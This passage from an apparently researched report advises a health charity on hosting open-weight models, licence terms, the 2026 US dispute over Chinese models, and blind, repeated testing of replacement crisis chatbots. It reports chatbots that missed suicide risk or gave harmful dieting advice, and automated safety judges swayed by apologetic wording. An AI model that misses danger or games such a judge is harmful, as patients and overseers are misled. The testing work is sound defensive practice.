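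The software that runs language models has security weaknesses of its own. In 2025, researchers at Cisco found more than 1,100 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Ollama, which Montagna and colleagues used, has no password protection unless the server's owner adds it. The same year, vLLM's developers fixed a flaw in an optional component. The flaw had the highest possible severity score and could have let an attacker run programs on the server.

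The model file can also be a risk, because some file formats for weights can contain code that runs when the server loads them. Nowak and colleagues list malicious weights first among their threats. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* reports that the US National Security Agency's guidance covers the model, its training data, the software around it, the hardware and outside suppliers. The charity should download weights only from the developer's page, in a format that cannot contain code, and check that the file matches the published fingerprint.

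Providers have breaches as well. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database containing users' chats open on the internet. Nobody has shown whether patients' messages are safer with a large provider or on a small organisation's server. A large provider employs far more security staff, but it is a bigger target. The charity would probably look after a server less well, but it could keep almost no text on it.

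### What the licences allow

An open model's licence sets conditions on its use, and these can vary between models from the same developer.

| Licence | Example | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-120b | Keep the notices and mark changed files when passing the model on |
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | Keep the copyright notice |
| Modified MIT | Kimi K2.5 | Also show the model's name in products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue |
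| Llama community licence | Llama 3.1, Llama 4 | Show "Built with Llama", follow Meta's usage policy, and ask Meta for a licence if the user's products had over 700 million monthly users when the model came out |
| Google's terms for health models | MedGemma | Obtain any approval that medical regulators require before clinical use |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are the simplest licences for a health service. Both allow any lawful use, including fine-tuning and commercial services. Apache 2.0 also gives users a licence to the developer's patents that cover the work, while the MIT licence does not mention patents.

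Meta's terms could cause the charity more difficulty. Its usage policy bars the unlicensed practice of medicine and other health professions, so the charity would want to have clinicians supervise the chat and to state clearly what it is for. Meta also does not license Llama 4 to companies based in the European Union, because the models process images as well as text. A British charity could use Llama 4 Scout, which was in one of the crisis studies, but an Irish one could not.

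Google describes MedGemma as a starting point for developers, although it looks like the natural choice for a health service. Google says the model's outputs are not meant to inform diagnosis or treatment directly, and that developers must adapt and validate the model for their own use. The charity alone would be responsible for that validation.

None of these licences comes with a warranty. If a model gives dangerous advice, the charity has no contract with the developer to rely on. However, the developer generally cannot withdraw an Apache or MIT licence from someone who keeps to its terms, even if it releases the next version under stricter ones. The charity should store a dated copy of the licence with the weights.

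### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

Most of the open models that did well in the crisis test come from four Chinese companies: Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). In 2026, American officials and members of Congress debated whether organisations should use them.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused all four companies and two others of extracting billions of tokens from American models in breach of their terms of use (*Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, September 2026). The companies allegedly used the tokens for distillation, which means training one model on another's replies. The accusation is against the developers, and it does not make a British charity's use of the weights unlawful.

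Another concern is dependence. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report after investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen accept that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. But they fear a repeat of Huawei, whose equipment spread through American phone networks before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. They also warn that a model's behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss.

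The report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*). The US government counts healthcare as critical infrastructure. If Congress adopted the recommendation, an American clinic that hired the charity might have to ask which model it used.

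The technology industry has opposed broad limits on open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI were among 32 companies and organisations that signed a statement supporting open models in July, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They argued that open models let organisations control their own data and avoid depending on one provider, but accepted that nobody can recall weights after their release. By 3 August the statement had more than 270 signatories (EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026)). Nearly 200 American start-ups also warned that a ban on Chinese models would put hundreds of them out of business, according to Constantin's *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (2026). The signatories had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that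 run open models and the start-ups rely on cheap open models.

By mid-October the US government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their makers on its export blacklist, the Entity List, for the copying (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Zhipu was already on that list, which restricts what American companies may send it. In November Reuters reported that officials were considering a rule requiring US companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, though it was unclear whether the idea would go ahead (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026, reprinted by ChinaTechNews).

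The supply of open models from China could also shrink. Uren (2026) wrote in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that Beijing was considering export restrictions that might cover them. According to the House committees, some newer Chinese licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The charity would keep any weights it had already downloaded, but it might not get a successor model.

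Where a model runs matters more for patients' privacy than which country it was made in. DeepSeek's own app sends messages to servers in China, and in January 2025 Italy's data protection regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. If the charity runs DeepSeek's weights on an isolated server in London, no data leaves that server. The model could still give slanted advice, so clinicians should closely check its replies about abortion and homosexuality, on which a Chinese developer's rules may differ from the charity's.

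A commissioner or funder might still object to a Chinese supplier, as the British government did in 2020 when it told phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The charity would then need another open model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra matched Qwen3-32B in the crisis test, but at 4 bits it needs 275 GB, compared with Qwen's 16 GB, so the charity would probably have to use it through a cloud company.

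## Testing a replacement before patients use it

The charity will probably have to change models every year or two, to its provider's next model or to an open one. Before each switch, its clinicians need to know whether the new model handles a suicidal patient at least as well as the old one. The procedure below works for any replacement, and the slowest step, writing the test conversations, only has to be done once.

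### What has broken in earlier changes

Few health services have published an account of changing models. Fraile Navarro and Peleg (2026), in *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion*, describe a chatbot that collects 41 facts from people with back pain. They wrote the first seven versions of its instructions with GPT-4o, and found that these did not work as expected with GPT-5. After two researchers had tried the GPT-5 version, the team added units for height and weight and numbered the long lists of answers. They advise other developers to keep using the version they have tested and to try a newer one occasionally.

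A worse case involved Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to the public. Experts had written all of Tessa's replies. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran it, added a feature that used generative AI to compose new ones, and some testers then received dieting advice that could harm people with eating disorders. Michigan Public (2023) reports that Cass's founder said the contract covered the upgrade, while the association's chief executive said nobody had told her organisation about it. The association took Tessa offline. Sending a chatbot the same test messages every week could catch a change like this, even if nobody announces it.

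A replacement model can also be better in one respect and worse in another. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each. On a 10-point scale, GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o for crisis detection (9.20 against 8.41) but lower for advice safety (9.28 against 9.70), which includes leaving some advice to professionals. The overall score barely changed. When the patient was a minor who self-harmed, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, advice safety was two points lower with GPT-5-mini. All the scores came from the researchers' own automated judge, which they do not report checking against other clinicians, so the direction of the changes is more useful than their size.

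Many developers do not test replacement models. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied public code on GitHub and estimated that 82% of switches away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Only 11% of the code changes added any kind of check. Some software hid the failure by turning the error into an apologetic chat message, and one app that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Many of these projects were probably hobbies, so health services may do better.

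### Building the test set

A random sample of 500 of the charity's conversations would contain about ten crises. The test set therefore has to over-represent them. One workable mix would be:

| Type of conversation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis, stated openly | 200 | A patient has a plan to kill herself tonight |
| Crisis, disclosed slowly or indirectly | 200 | A patient asks about tablet doses, then mentions giving away her cat |
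| Crisis mixed with a sexual health question | 100 | Missed pills, and a wish to be dead |
| Contraception and sexual health | 100 | Which test to take after unprotected sex |
| Low mood without immediate danger | 50 | Poor sleep after a break-up |
| Sounds dangerous but is not | 50 | "I'm dying of embarrassment" |

The last three groups matter because a model that gave every patient a helpline number and nothing else would do well on the crisis cases. About a fifth of the set should be in other languages patients use, such as Polish and Urdu, and clinicians fluent in those languages should score that part.

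The charity can use patients' ordinary conversations in tests if the patients agree. For crises, counsellors should invent the patients, so that nobody has to ask a suicidal person for permission. Seegmiller and colleagues combined the two approaches by removing identifying details from real messages and basing artificial ones on them. The charity would need patients' agreement for that too.

Counsellors can write 100 fictional patients and vary each in five ways, for example by age, spelling or the point at which the danger emerges. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, that used similar variations. The researchers tested the tool on 60 cases, each under 16 conditions, including one in which family or friends played down the symptoms. UNMC's abstract of the study, *ChatGPT Health performance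 in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reports that the tool rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were.

Each test should cover a whole conversation. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested four models on 2,160 simulated crises that developed in stages. GPT-5's replies improved the situation 76% of the time at the first stage, its lowest rate, and 93% of the time by the fourth. Over the first four stages, 26% of replies from Sao10k Euryale, an open model, improved the situation. At the fifth stage, which only the homicide scenarios reached, 87% of its replies made the situation worse.

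The patient's messages can come from a script or from another model. A script gives both candidates identical messages, but it stops making sense if a model asks a question that the script does not answer. A simulated patient can answer, but it needs careful preparation. When Pombal and colleagues left out the detailed life stories, their simulated patients used a few generic ones. Without instructions on style, the simulated patients wrote messages almost ten times as long as people's. The charity could use scripts for the openly stated crises and simulated patients for the slow disclosures. An open model should play the patients, since the charity can keep the same version for years.

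### Writing down the unacceptable failures

Clinicians should agree on the failures that rule out a model before they see any of its replies, because it is easy to excuse a fault in a model that everyone already wants to use. For the charity, a conversation would fail if the model:

- did not notice a danger that the patient had mentioned, or never asked about it
- gave a patient with a plan to die no route to urgent help
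- ended the conversation or refused to reply after a disclosure
- explained how to self-harm or how much of a drug would kill
- agreed that the patient deserved abuse or that others would be better off without her
- ruled out emergency contraception without asking which pill she takes and when she missed it.

An empty or half-finished reply in a crisis would also count as a failure, whether the model or a filter caused it.

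Published research supports counting ended conversations. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes five safety behaviours that four licensed mental health professionals defined in 2025 for judging replies to people in crisis. Few of the six models in that study consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. In a later study, the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite the patient to keep talking as signs of suicide risk increased.

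The charity also needs a rule for mixed results. If a successor detects more crises but gives looser advice about panic attacks, as in Keeman and Keeman's comparison, the charity must already have decided how much looser that advice can be.

### Scoring blind, and checking an automated judge

Clinicians should score the old and new models' conversations in random order, without knowing which model produced each one. The person who prepares the files should remove clues such as differences in layout. Without blinding, a clinician who spent weeks adjusting the old model may favour it.

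A 12-turn conversation contains about 2,300 words and takes around ten minutes to read and score. Scoring 500 crisis cases for two models takes 167 hours. Having a second clinician score a fifth of them brings the total to 200 hours, or three clinicians working full-time for two weeks. The second scores measure how far the clinicians agree, and a third person can settle disagreements. The charity can reuse the old model's scores at the next change if it mixes a few old conversations into each batch to keep the readers blind.

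An automated judge could score the other 200 cases, but someone has to check it first. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, checked automated judges at Verint, a software company whose system answers questions from customer service staff in about 5.3 million chats a month. Three people graded 146 answers by hand, without seeing the automated scores. On the company's own questions, the best judge accepted 90% of the correct answers but also 38% of the wrong ones. On public test questions, it accepted only 10% of the wrong ones. A judge's published accuracy may therefore not hold for another service's conversations.

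The important figure for the charity is the share of clinician-failed conversations that the judge passes. A good model may produce too few failures to measure this, so counsellors can write 100 bad conversations and mix them in. Some should be warm and apologetic but miss the danger, because Keeman and Keeman cite research in which apologetic wording strongly biased automated safety judges. Clinicians should read every conversation the judge fails and a random sample of those it passes.

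### Testing the configuration that patients will meet

The test should go through a copy of the charity's own server, with the same instructions, guidance documents, filters, crisis classifier and reply limit as the live chat. If the charity tests the model on the provider's website, it will miss faults in those other parts. ChatGPT Health was supposed to show a crisis line banner to users who described thoughts of self-harm. According to Medical Economics, the banner sometimes appeared in lower-risk conversations and failed to appear when users described specific plans.

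An open model needs testing with its weights rounded exactly as they will be in live use. Its reply format also needs testing. Verint's team rejected both of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models because they did not reliably produce the structured reply that the product required. Qwen3-32B had the same fault, but adding examples to the instructions fixed it. The team chose Qwen with reasoning switched off, because reasoning made its style worse. When Qwen replaced Claude 3 Haiku, the estimated share of correct answers to the company's questions rose by about 10 percentage points. Rewriting the instructions for another candidate, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, brought no clear gain, so the charity should try its existing 1,500-token instructions first.

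Microsoft's *Design to support foundation model life cycles* similarly advises customers to test every change to the model, instructions, settings or reference documents, and to keep each tested combination together in live use. If the charity sends some patients' requests to a new model, it must send the new instructions with them. Microsoft also recommends turning off automatic upgrades and recording which combination produced each reply.

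Because replies vary, the charity should run each case several times. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 public test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted a model as reliably worse on a question if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, yet the newer model was reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions. Xu and Wu had picked question sets on which the models sometimes failed, so the share could be smaller elsewhere. They also cite a study of small open models in which asking each question once missed 42% of the real changes.

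If a model fails a case one time in ten, five runs have a 41% chance of showing the failure at least once, and 20 runs have an 88% chance. The charity could run the whole set five times and the 50 hardest cases 20 times. Five runs of 700 cases would cost about $335 on GPT-6.1 Sol, far less than the clinicians' time. An automated judge can check the repeats, and clinicians can read whatever it flags.

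Running the crisis cases five times also means sending 30,000 requests about suicide and abuse, about six times what the charity normally sends in a month. The charity should warn the provider in writing first, or the test could trigger the provider's abuse monitoring.

### What a clean result proves

If the new model misses no crisis in 500 cases, the charity can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is no higher than about 0.6%. With a true miss rate of *p*, the chance of 500 passes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>500</sup>, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. The rule of three, a shortcut for tests with no failures, gives the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of cases.

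| Cases with no missed crisis | Highest likely miss rate | Missed conversations a month, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | up to 12 |
| 500 | 0.6% | up to 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to 1.2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 0.4 |

One miss in 500 raises the limit to about 0.95%. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the charity would need about 3,000 cases without a miss, which would take 500 hours to read for one model. It could instead review its live crisis conversations, but at 400 a month, reaching 3,000 would take nearly eight months.

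The rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble real patients. Running 300 cases ten times does not produce 3,000 independent cases. If the five variants of each invented patient tend to pass or fail together, the charity has effectively tested 100 patients, and the limit is closer to 3%. Fifty crisis cases in Urdu with no misses show only that the miss rate in that language is probably below 6%. These limits are a good reason to keep a separate crisis classifier and a counsellor on call, even after a perfect score.

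### Comparing the two models case by case

Since both models take the same test, the charity can compare them on each case. Suppose the 500 crisis cases come out like this:

| | Old model passes | Old model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **New model passes** | 480 | 3 |
| **New model fails** | 12 | 5 |

The 485 cases on which the models agree do not show which is better. Of the 15 on which they differ, the new model failed 12 and the old one failed 3. If the models were equally good, each of these cases would be like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 15 tosses is 576 in 32,768, or 1.8%. Doubling it, to allow for a difference in either direction, gives *p* = 0.035. This calculation is called the sign test, and a result below 0.05 is usually taken to mean that chance is an unlikely explanation. The charity should not switch to the new model yet.

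A team that compared the totals, 17 failures against 8, as if they came from two different sets of cases would get a *p* of about 0.07 and might wrongly conclude that there was no real difference.

A high *p* does not prove that the new model is safe. If the new model failed five cases that the old one passed, and the old one failed one that the new one passed, *p* would be 0.22, but clinicians would still want to read those five conversations. The charity should also set aside about 100 cases that nobody uses while adjusting the instructions, because a team can rewrite instructions until a model passes the cases used for adjustment without improving how it handles new ones.

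### Shadow running, then a small share of patients

In a shadow run, the charity's server sends each live message to both models but shows the patient only the old model's reply. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk uses, because staff can check accuracy and safety without exposing patients to the new model's replies. Two weeks would cover about 9,300 conversations, including about 190 crises, all of which clinicians could read.

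In shadow running, each patient message responds to the old model's reply, so the test shows how the new model handles a single turn but not how it leads someone through a disclosure. The charity also sends real messages to the new model's provider. If that is a different company, the charity needs the paperwork for a second provider in place before the run starts.

The next step is to give the new model a small share of new conversations, perhaps 5%, or about 33 a day. The server should assign each conversation entirely to one model. Microsoft's upgrade tool similarly keeps conversations in progress on the previous model, and it lets staff restore the earlier version, according to the company's *Upgrade or switch models with Ask AI (preview)*.

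At 5%, the new model would handle only about nine crisis conversations in two weeks. Even if it missed none of them, its true miss rate could be more than one in four, so this stage adds little evidence about crises. It is better at exposing practical faults. The AI Wire's *Microsoft Foundry details six-phase process for migrating LLM models* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's guidance, describes an invented retailer whose trial with live customers exposed slow replies that earlier tests had not caught. The retailer moved that part of its service back to the old model. The charity should run its own trial when counsellors are on duty and have them follow every crisis conversation on the new model.

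Before the trial starts, the health service should decide what would stop it. One unacceptable failure could mean returning all patients to the old model within minutes, while a rise in empty replies or requests for a human could prompt an investigation. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in diagnostic laboratories, recommends warning and stop thresholds of this kind, along with a named person who approves each update, a record of changes and a plan for returning to the previous version. The trial must also end well before the old model's retirement date.

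Checks should continue after the switch. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analysed real health conversations from four countries in the Global South and found that newer ChatGPT versions were no less risky than older ones. An automated judge scored the conversations, but the finding is still a reason to review live conversations as well as test cases. *Evolution of guideline-based male infertility responses by large language models* put the same 88 questions to three chatbots in 2025 and 2026 and found that ChatGPT and DeepSeek had improved, while Perplexity had got worse on two measures.

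### Fitting the work into the notice period

These are estimates for a charity with three clinicians available for scoring:

| Step | First change | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Write the test set and the list of failures | 6 weeks | none |
| Adjust the instructions | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Score blind | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Correct faults and test again | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Shadow run | 2 weeks | 1 week |
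| Small share of patients | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| **Total** | **18 weeks** | **7 weeks** |

The first change fits within OpenAI's usual six months' notice, but not within the three months it gave for GPT-4o or Anthropic's 60 days. Later changes fit within 60 days, with about 11 days to spare. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports a similar reduction in time at Tursio, a software company, where the first change took a couple of months and a fixed set of tests cut later ones to a couple of weeks.

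On Azure, the charity may not be able to use the full notice period. Microsoft makes a replacement available on Global deployments about 90 days before the old model retires, but only about 30 days before in regions where customers have reserved capacity. The AI Wire reports that ordinary regional deployments get about two weeks. A charity that must keep inference in London would therefore have almost no time for a shadow run with real messages.

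In the Microsoft blog article *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry*, Nagvekar (2026) advises customers to start evaluating replacements as soon as Microsoft marks a model as legacy or deprecated and, for regulated services, to upgrade manually with explicit approval. The advice is sound, but the article's sample code scores replies only on relevance, use of sources and content safety. None of these scores would detect a failure to ask a suicidal patient about her plans, so the charity needs its own criteria.

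The charity should write the test set now, while it has no deadline, and score the model it already uses. It can then test promising successors and one or two open models every few months. Slow scoring can make the results obsolete. In a 2025 study, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, physicians rated 888 chatbot answers collected in late 2024, but the developers updated the chatbots before the ratings were complete.

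If no candidate has passed by the retirement date, the charity should use its second approved model or, if it has none, close the automated chat until a model passes.
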